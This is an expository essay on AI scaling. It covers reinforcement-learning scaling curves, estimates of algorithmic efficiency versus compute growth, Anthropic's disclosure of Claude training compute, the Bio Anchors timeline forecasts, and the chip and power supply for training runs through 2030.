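R is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C is the RL compute, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include this work, reports that the experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

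To see what the formula implies, take an invented run that starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60%, reaches its halfway point at 1,000 GPU-hours and has B equal to 1:

- at 100 GPU-hours, the pass rate is 33%;
- at 1,000, it is 45%;
- at 10,000, it is 57%;
- at 100,000, it is 60%.

Each of the first two tenfold increases adds 12 percentage points, and the third adds 2. A developer who stopped at 10,000 GPU-hours would see three results on a straight line and might expect nearly 70% from the next run.

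Most real RL runs end before anyone can tell whether performance will plateau or keep rising with the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only at a late stage, far beyond what most researchers can afford, and that several teams fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both the straight line and a curve that levels off matched the paper's own data almost perfectly. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less so for coding and planning. That is a very small range compared with pretraining, where the 2020 law covered eight orders of magnitude.

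A ceiling in this formula is also specific to one model, one training recipe and one kind of problem. No pass rate can exceed 100%, so any such curve has to flatten eventually, and a developer can then switch to harder problems. Khatri and colleagues treat raising the ceiling and reaching it sooner as separate goals. Model size made the biggest difference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports that a large mixture-of-experts model, using a sixth of the RL compute, matched and then overtook a model with 8 billion parameters.

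That result links RL to pretraining, since a larger pretrained model gained more from the same practice. A more important limitation is that Khatri and colleagues tested their models on new problems of the same type as the training problems. Their curves therefore can't show whether practice at mathematics, which predictably improves mathematics, also makes a model better at law or management. The second premise depends on that broader improvement if it is a claim about general ability.

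### What RL and inference cost

Toby Ord, who doubts the returns on pretraining, is more pessimistic about RL. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay from 2025, he compared the charts that OpenAI had published for o1, which showed its score on a mathematics competition as RL compute and inference compute increased. Both lines were roughly straight on a logarithmic axis, but the line for RL was only about half as steep. If a gain takes k times the inference compute, it therefore takes about k² times the RL compute:

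- 100 times the inference compute ≈ 10,000 times the RL compute
- 1,000 times the inference compute ≈ 1,000,000 times the RL compute

Ord estimated that the second line is about what it takes to match one full generation of GPT models, which OpenAI had previously achieved with roughly a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. Scaling RL seemed to take little compute at first because developers started with almost no RL and could multiply it many times before it added much to the total. They can't repeat those early increases because they no longer start from such a small amount.

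Later models have improved more than these numbers would suggest. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 a year later, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by about 10 points, while pretraining loss stayed close to GPT-4's. That rise is nearly half the gap between GPT-4 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. If a full generation's gain takes a million times as much RL compute, nearly half of that gain takes several hundred times as much. OpenAI may have achieved part of that increase, since o1 was an early attempt, but it probably also learned to get more from each unit of RL compute.

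Ord's estimate describes one model, one training method and one exam, all from 2024. It is a reasonable warning about adding compute without improving methods, but a poor forecast of what developers can achieve while their methods are still improving. The warning about inference has held up better, because customers pay for long reasoning each time they ask a question.

### Progress since the first reasoning models

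OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first widely used reasoning models, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Given the link between the index and time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete is multiplied by about nine each year at the faster rate, and by about two and a half at the slower rate.

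Other measurements also show an acceleration but differ on the details. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. That date could easily be five months off because it is based on so few record-setting models, but something other than reasoning may also have started the acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability. Three measures showed a clear acceleration, and separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted them best. The fourth, based on the WeirdML test, showed none. In that test, a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, though it also had only a year of earlier data for comparison.

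The three measures on which progress sped up draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that models may not have improved as fast at other kinds of work. It also cautions that "reasoning" covers several changes that happened within a few months of one another, including more RL, more inference compute and the long written reasoning itself.

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running forum thread, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Many people attributed Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents helping AI researchers. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL on reasoning caused both accelerations and that Anthropic got to it later. If so, each company has had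 one lasting increase in speed from RL, and there's no particular reason to expect a second.

### Scaling or a new idea

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) calls the turn to inference-time reasoning a "paradigm shift", because laws and forecasts had assumed that progress would come from larger pretraining runs. Kaplan has instead described the same development as more scaling. In a talk summarised in *Scaling Laws and the Road to Human-Level AI*, he argued that performance improves predictably with compute in both pretraining and RL.

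The figures for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 allow a rough estimate of whether more of the older method could have produced the same gain. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. If the lower loss caused all of that gain and the relationship were linear, a chat model would need a loss of about 0.84 to match o3's 149 points. The loss of OpenAI's models was still near 0.876 with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a year after o3 came out, and then fell to 0.76.

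On this reading, RL was a shortcut to a score that pretraining alone might have reached more than a year later. The assumption favors pretraining, however, because improvements in later training may explain much of GPT-4.5's gain. Some long calculations may also be impossible for any chat model of practical size unless it writes down the steps. Nobody has published scores for a model trained to a loss of 0.76 without RL, which would be the obvious test.

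Reasoning models are prosaic in Christiano's sense, whether or not they count as scaling, because neither reinforcement learning nor written-out reasoning required a new theory of intelligence.

The scaling hypothesis also remains viable, provided that its list of existing methods includes RL, as Branwen's did in 2020. But this version requires a stronger second premise than the version that relies on text prediction. Pretraining improves a model at everything people write about, without developers having to decide in advance what it should learn. RL improves a model at tasks that developers can set and check. If the skills it teaches carry over to work that no program can grade, more compute can still produce general ability. If they don't, someone has to build practice tasks for one occupation after another, and progress will depend on that work as much as on compute.

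## How much of the progress comes from compute and how much from better algorithms

OpenAI used about 3,000 times as much compute for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-3, if the outside estimate is right. In the six years between the two models, developers also improved their training methods, so they now get more out of each FLOP. If most of the progress came from those improvements, "scaling" doesn't describe it accurately.

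Algorithmic efficiency, the usual measure of progress in algorithms, is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches last year's loss with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. "Algorithm" here covers the design of the network, the training settings and often the choice of training text.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. Suppose that in one year a developer uses four times as much compute and triples its efficiency:

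4 × 3 = 12

The new model should then perform about as well as one trained with the old method on 12 times the compute. If both trends continue, the effect builds up quickly:

| Year | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| 3 | 64 | 27 | 1,728 |

Because compute and efficiency gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms. The fourfold increase in compute accounts for log 4 / log 12, or 56%, of the twelvefold combined growth, and the threefold efficiency gain from better methods accounts for the other 44%. The 2020 scaling law, with its exponent of 0.05, gives nearly the same split. Quadrupling compute lowers the loss by 6.7%, tripling efficiency lowers it by 5.3%, and doing both lowers it by 11.7%.

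The growth in compute in this example is realistic. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated growth of about fourfold a year for the largest models since 2018, and about fivefold a year for the largest language models since mid-2020.

Effective compute is meaningful only if the old method could have reached the new performance with enough compute, which is also the test of whether a new method is consistent with the scaling hypothesis. The gain must also be about the same in small and large runs, or no single number can describe it. Recent experiments suggest that the most important gains varied with the size of the run.

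### How researchers estimate efficiency

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. It analysed hundreds of language models and, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), concluded that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. That is a doubling every eight months, or 2.8-fold growth a year. Compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over a similar period, so better algorithms contributed a little under 40% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

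It is hard to separate the two by studying past models, because developers with more compute may also have had better methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this bias may reduce the estimated gain by about a factor of ten. Even after that reduction, the gain would average about twofold a year over the 11 years.

Other estimates look reassuringly similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three of them:

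- Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency grows about fourfold a year, which means halving every six months.
- An earlier paper by Gundlach and others put growth at around threefold a year, which means halving every seven and a half months.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the threefold figure is based on the falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, rather than on training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

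The same article raises the possibility that most of the measured progress came from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effect of updating the model recipe from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, with the effect of updating the training text from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens to much larger collections with more sophisticated filtering. The text mattered more in their results, although they call it naive to conclude that most of AI's progress from 2019 to 2024 was just better data engineering.

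Gundlach and colleagues are more cautious about data. They cite a comparison in which most of the older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, though the creators of one newer dataset claimed a factor of ten. Such comparisons are difficult because a model trained on filtered web pages will probably do best when tested on other filtered web pages.

If better training text explains much of the gain, "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name too. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes the advances of 2022 to 2024 largely to scaling up, but reports signs of more substantial algorithmic change since then. Its examples include new network designs from DeepSeek and Google; Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training; and reinforcement learning, whose success depended partly on better pretraining data.

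### Methods that help more in larger runs

An innovation is scale-dependent if its benefit grows with the size of the training run, so it may save almost no compute in a small experiment but a great deal when training a frontier model.

To look for such innovations, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time in a small modern transformer and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. No component they tested made as much as a twofold difference. Together, all the changes since the older LSTM design made training 7.9 times as efficient in these small runs. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so some of the improvements must overlap.

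The team then trained networks of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. A modern transformer kept about the same advantage over a 2017-style one at every size. The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell.

Such a gap can widen without any further ideas if loss falls along a steeper curve for one method than for the other. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls as C^−0.08 with an old method and as C^−0.10 with a new one, and that the two methods are equal at C = 1. (The exponents and units are invented.) To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs:

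C^(0.10/0.08) = C^1.25

The new method is therefore C^0.25 times as efficient, which is 10 times when C is 10,000 and 100 times when C is 100 million.

Chinchilla's balance between model size and data is also scale-dependent, for a different reason. The 2020 recipe worked almost as well for runs of the size that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but it put too little text into larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues combined these results with estimates from the literature and extended them to a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

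| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency | Grows with scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | Yes |
| From the 2020 recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | No |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | Mostly |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of research may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in hardware. A university group could therefore gain much less than a large company from the same algorithmic progress.

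The total is still a factor of 6.5 below the 2024 estimate, and it depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformers in these experiments had 29 million parameters. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training one would take about 10^17 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the run in the table. The LSTM results are also uncertain, because few researchers have worked out how to scale LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap. The general finding is more secure than the figure of 352, because the scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain when the team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction.

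### Why the credit is hard to divide

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example that shows the problem. Suppose that a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A developer who moves from an ordinary network at 10^20 to a mixture of experts at 10^25 increases effective compute by a factor of 400,000. The credit depends on the order of the steps:

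- If the developer adopts the new design first, the design contributes a factor of 1.1 and the extra compute a factor of about 364,000.
- If the developer scales up first, the extra compute contributes a factor of 100,000 and the design a factor of 4.

The remaining factor of 3.6 exists only because the developer both increased compute and improved the algorithms, so better measurement cannot attribute it to either one alone.

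Estimates of efficiency growth also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, all built in the same way. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no growth when compared with ordinary transformers, because the models are always about twice as efficient. Measured efficiency can therefore rise quickly over the long run even if developers have found nothing new recently.

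Davidson thinks this matters less for AI companies' internal figures, because the companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, which leaves training compute little time to grow. He is concerned about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster while the supply of chips stays almost fixed. If growing compute inflated earlier efficiency gains, those gains are a misleading guide to such a period.

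He compares two ways of measuring a year's progress, again with invented numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. With the 2025 methods, matching the 2026 model would take 10^26:

10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

The company could instead use its 2026 methods in a run of only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. This is the relevant figure for a period when compute hardly grows.

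Davidson considers the difference small, though he is guessing about how companies measure progress. In his example, progress at fixed compute is about a quarter slower on a logarithmic scale, which could matter to a forecast that depends on a threshold. Repeated every year, the gap would compound to a factor of about 18 in a decade. So scale dependence can be a minor correction in a single year and still explain much of the progress between 2012 and 2023.

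### Anthropic's figures for Claude

These studies stop at 2023, and developers have kept most of the later evidence secret. But on 4 December 2026, McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each.

McCandlish concluded that compute is a poorer guide to progress at the frontier than people expect, because much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he also expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms. Progress could then speed up even if training runs barely grow. He acknowledged that Anthropic would lose some of its competitive advantage by publishing the figure, and said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their data. Anthropic benefits from being seen as efficient, but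 it also supports a lower legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would bring more of its own models under regulation.

Kaplan went further the same day, arguing, in 机器之心's paraphrase, that rapid algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in ability. A developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one training run.

The disclosed totals include reinforcement learning, but the compute for a training run doesn't include the experiments that led to it. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, counting only the small model's run would also leave out the compute used to train the larger one.

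"Most" allows for important exceptions. In the forum thread that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates the size of leading models, wrote that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, having used more, and that the same is probably true of Opus 5.5. He guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26, down from his earlier estimate of 3 × 10^26 for that generation. Anthropic has not confirmed any of these guesses.

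Outside estimates for the largest models are about ten times higher than McCandlish's figure. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic trained the model with around 10^27 FLOP. The analysis adds that this roughly matches Epoch AI's long-term trend, and that reliable estimates were hard to find. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is in the same range.

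Greenblatt reasoned from the amount of computing power Anthropic had. To see how much this method leaves open, suppose that a company runs 200,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 40% of their top speed:

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP

If the company trains with less precise numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast, the total is 1.2 × 10^27. If it uses only a tenth of the chips for the run and the rest for experiments and customers, the total falls to about 10^26. The number of chips a company has therefore sets an upper limit on the compute for a training run, but the actual run could use much less.

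McCandlish's statement is consistent with an estimate of 10^27 FLOP for Mythos, since Mythos could be an exception. But it suggests that better methods played a larger role in the other models. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, so a Claude model below 10^26 used less than five times as much. If efficiency tripled every year for three years, a 27-fold gain, better methods would account for at least two-thirds of the growth in effective compute between GPT-4 and such a model, compared with 44% in the worked example. This is only a rough guide, because it compares models from two companies and assumes the rate of efficiency growth.

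Anthropic's loss figures suggest the same thing. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.250 for Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 0.243 for Opus 5.5, released in September. Opus is the smaller line of models, but Opus 5.5 predicted text better and scored 177 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 170 for Fable 5. Better methods are the obvious explanation, but Anthropic may also have trained Opus 5.5 on more text, and a smaller model trained for longer can use just as much compute.

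### Whether ideas or experiments drive progress

One interpretation of the disclosure is that progress now comes mainly from researchers finding better methods. If models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can advance the frontier while others use several times as much, the size of the training run no longer separates the best models from the rest. On this reading, progress could continue even if training runs stopped growing.

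However, researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. According to 机器之心, Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic training data and RL all consume large amounts of it. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* likewise treats the total capacity for research and development as crucial to progress, alongside the size of the largest training runs.

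Scale-dependent innovations increase the need for large experiments. A method that saves 10% of compute in a small test could save 75% in a frontier run, while another with the same test result could still save only 10%. Researchers can't tell them apart without larger experiments. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute could therefore slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use. They also suggest that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better, and a laboratory that could run only small experiments would reject them.

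Some proposals for slowing AI development assume that research compute matters for progress. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting all the compute that companies use to improve their models' abilities, and treats work that needs little compute as negligible. If new ideas took little compute to test, such a limit would not slow much of the progress.

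The case for experiments seems stronger the more scale-dependent the major advances were, but nobody has measured how strong it is. Spending compute on experiments is also a different kind of scaling from the one in Branwen's hypothesis, which was about training larger networks. A company that spends most of its compute on thousands of experiments and then trains a fairly modest model is scaling up its research. Its success would show that compute is valuable, but not that a larger model trained in the old way would have done as well.

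Reinforcement learning makes the contributions of compute and algorithms even harder to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but with much higher inference costs. That gain came from a change of method, but it also required more compute for RL. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 came from its late adoption of large-scale RL, then the progress that McCandlish credits to algorithms also required more compute.

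To settle how much each factor contributed, companies would have to publish each model's training compute alongside its loss and test scores. They would also need to do four training runs on the same text, one for each combination of old or new method and old or new amount of compute. These runs would show how much of the gain comes from the method alone, from compute alone, and from having both. Davidson's calculation at fixed compute makes part of this comparison, and he urges companies to publish such data.

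To work out what it took to discover a training method, outsiders would need more than data on training runs. They would need to know how much compute each company uses for experiments, and how the rate of discovery changes when that amount does. Past trends make it hard to separate the effect of compute from that of researchers, because companies added both at the same time. A company that kept its experimental compute flat for a year would be a better test. If its methods kept improving at the old rate, ideas would be the main constraint, and if they improved much more slowly, compute would be. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how companies allocate their compute, which would supply part of this information.

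The test will become harder to interpret as AI takes over more of the research. AI systems that do research run on the same chips as the experiments, so a company can get more ideas by spending more on inference. Even an advance that came from reasoning alone, without experiments, would then require compute.

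## Whether enough compute and data will be available

The third premise of the argument for scaling is that developers can get enough compute and data. Nobody knows how much is enough, so forecasters have estimated it indirectly from the brain, the loss formula and past progress. The brain-based estimates alone range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, while GPT-6 Astra took about 10^27 FLOP to train. Supply is easier to forecast because data centres and power plants take years to build and are hard to hide.

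### Forecasts from biology

Ajeya Cotra, who later co-wrote METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss curve, circulated the best-known forecast as a draft in 2020. It asks when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains the method, which has four steps:

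1. Estimate how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower that figure year by year as algorithms improve.
3. Estimate how much compute a developer could buy each year.
4. Find the year in which the developer can afford enough.

For the first step, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of compute can produce general intelligence. There are several ways to count the compute that went into a brain, and each gives a different "anchor".

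| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much compute as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power and feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
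| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | As much compute as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these figures are far too low.

The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. Cotra measures it in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much data as a person takes in during a second, which for text is three or four words. The compute for a neural network anchor is then:

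training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × data points × subjective seconds per data point

A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that runs a company might not get feedback on a decision for months. Cotra considered feedback delays, or horizons, from one second to a billion seconds, and called the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast.

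She gave little weight to the lifetime anchor, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor rests on the rough assumption that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with the processing power of a nematode worm.

To work out what developers could afford after 2025, Cotra assumed that:

- algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years;
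- the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million;
- spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

If efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows each year by a factor of:

1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5

The full calculation gave an 8% chance of a transformative model before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

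### What went wrong with the date

According to the 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's forecast was close on spending and prices but far off on algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, but she had expected only about 30%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that the retrospective attributes to her forecast and a later version by Tom Davidson.

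A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Getting from GPT-3's compute to the medium-horizon anchor takes a factor of about 10^11:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 28 | 2048 |
| 3.6-fold (the expected rate in the retrospective) | 20 | 2040 |
| 10.7-fold (the measured rate) | 11 | 2031 |

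John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version and got 2030.

Cotra based the efficiency estimate mainly on image classifiers, for which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but not at an ability that no model has yet. The retrospective cites later research that found efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra said she spent less time on this part than on any other, and in *Draft report on AI timelines* she called the numbers "very much in flux".

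The choice of anchor has a limited effect on the forecast date. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, a thousandfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only three years. The retrospective reports that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

The weakest assumption is that any of these quantities measures how much compute advanced AI needs. If efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2026, GPT-6 Astra's training was equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is 70 times the lifetime anchor and about 1/150 of the short-horizon anchor. AI hasn't yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which suggests that Cotra was right to consider the lifetime anchor too low, though new technology can take years to have its full effect.

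Forecasters have since looked for measurable quantities on which to base their estimates. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes the AI Futures Model, which originally used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder". An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

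### Forecasts from loss

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed a method in 2023 that needs no comparison with brains. The gap between a model's loss and the floor in the loss formula measures how much its predictions differ from human writing. Because of this difference, each token the model writes gives a reader a little evidence that no person wrote it. As loss approaches the floor, the reader needs more text to be sure. If the reader would need more text than a scientific paper contains, the model can write a paper that readers can't tell from a human one.

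Hoffmann's formula shows where a figure of 10^35 FLOP could come from. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run has 2.9 × 10^16 parameters and 5.8 × 10^17 tokens, and its distance from the floor is:

406.4/(2.9 × 10^16)^0.34 + 410.7/(5.8 × 10^17)^0.28 ≈ 0.0054

An ideal reader reaches odds of 100 to 1 when the evidence adds up to ln 100, or about 4.6. At 0.0054 per token, that takes 4.6/0.0054 ≈ 850 tokens. People are worse judges, and if they need ten times as much text (a guess), the model can fool them for 8,500 tokens, or around 6,000 words, a typical length for a paper.

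Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) presents a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The sceptic uses the figure of 10^35 FLOP to argue that scaling will fail, because reaching it would take a billion times more compute than the largest models of the time used and 100,000 times more text than developers seemed to have. The believer replies that it is remarkable for a shortage of text to be the main obstacle, since this would mean that a simple program could produce a human-level mind if it had enough text.

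The figure depends heavily on the fitted constants. Under the corrected formula from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model gets equally close to its floor with about 10^32 FLOP, a thousand times less compute. No experiment has come near either scale, so the method can't support even a rough date.

It also sets a stricter test than the second premise requires. A model can do useful research without imitating human prose perfectly, and reinforcement learning improves its reasoning without lowering its pretraining loss. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in August 2026, 6% of new mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. The models available then had used around 10^27 FLOP or less. The 10^35 figure is better read as a generous upper estimate for learning from text alone than as a requirement for AGI.

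### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a simpler forecast in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He counted how many factors of ten separated past models and projected the same trends forward. Compute would grow by about half a factor of ten (half an order of magnitude) a year and better algorithms would add another half, so effective compute, which combines the two, would grow ten-thousandfold in four years. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing limits on what a trained model can do, for example by letting it reason at length or use a computer.

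The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years, and Aschenbrenner compared it to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. He expected another jump of that size by 2027 and called AGI by that year "strikingly plausible".

Aschenbrenner's forecast for compute has held up well. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is 45 times GPT-4's, a growth rate of 0.47 orders of magnitude a year over three and a half years. He also expected the largest cluster of 2026 to have the computing power of a million H100 chips, draw about a gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars. The largest site now slightly exceeds that. For 2028 he projected the equivalent of ten million H100s and ten gigawatts, but current plans for individual sites fall well short of both.

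His weakest assumption is the conversion from orders of magnitude to school ages. There's no unit of capability in which the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 equals the next one, and unhobbling can't be measured in FLOP. He was right that unhobbling would matter, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months later. His date for AGI can't be fully judged until the end of 2027, and the answer may then depend on how people define AGI.

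### The forecast for 2030

For the supply, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, is the most detailed forecast to check. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. It estimated separately how large a run each constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
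|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the training run | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The delays arise because a training program must finish one batch of text before starting the next. More chips can process a larger batch, but beyond a certain size, larger batches help much less. A separate Epoch AI study, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, found that moving data between chips becomes a limit at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the forecast for 2030, unless developers can make batches much larger.

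The largest training runs have so far grown about as fast as forecast. Fourfold annual growth from 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would give 8 × 10^26 by 2026, and Astra's estimate is 9.4 × 10^26. But much of that growth came early. Grok-3 had already used 4.6 × 10^26 in early 2025, and the record has only about doubled since.

The largest training run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from now on to reach the forecast 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest runs grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach about 5 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2030, a quarter of the forecast. They can grow faster than total capacity only if developers devote a larger share of the world's chips to them or train for longer.

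### What one cluster can do in three months

Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, shows what is already possible. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated in August that the site performs 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second, using 8-bit numbers. At that time it had about 440,000 Nvidia chips, so each chip performs about 5 × 10^15. In late November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) raised the estimate to about 585,000 chips. If they all worked on one training run for 90 days at 40% of their top speed:

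585,000 × (5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 9 × 10^27 FLOP

This is almost ten times GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute. It would be about five times with 16-bit numbers, which these chips process about half as fast.

No developer is likely to use the site this way, because Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share it with SpaceXAI, and companies also need chips to run experiments and serve customers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also warns against treating a data centre as one training run. Its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time.

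Meta's planned Hyperion site would have 5.2 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.5 million at Colossus 2. Epoch AI uses this measure for the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed as the site. At 40% of peak speed, Hyperion could deliver about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in three months and 10^29 in nine, which is half the amount forecast for 2030. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

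### Chips and power

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If the leading company had a fifth of the world's chips, the world total would have to be about 100 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the total had reached 15 million. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in early 2028, two years before the forecast date.

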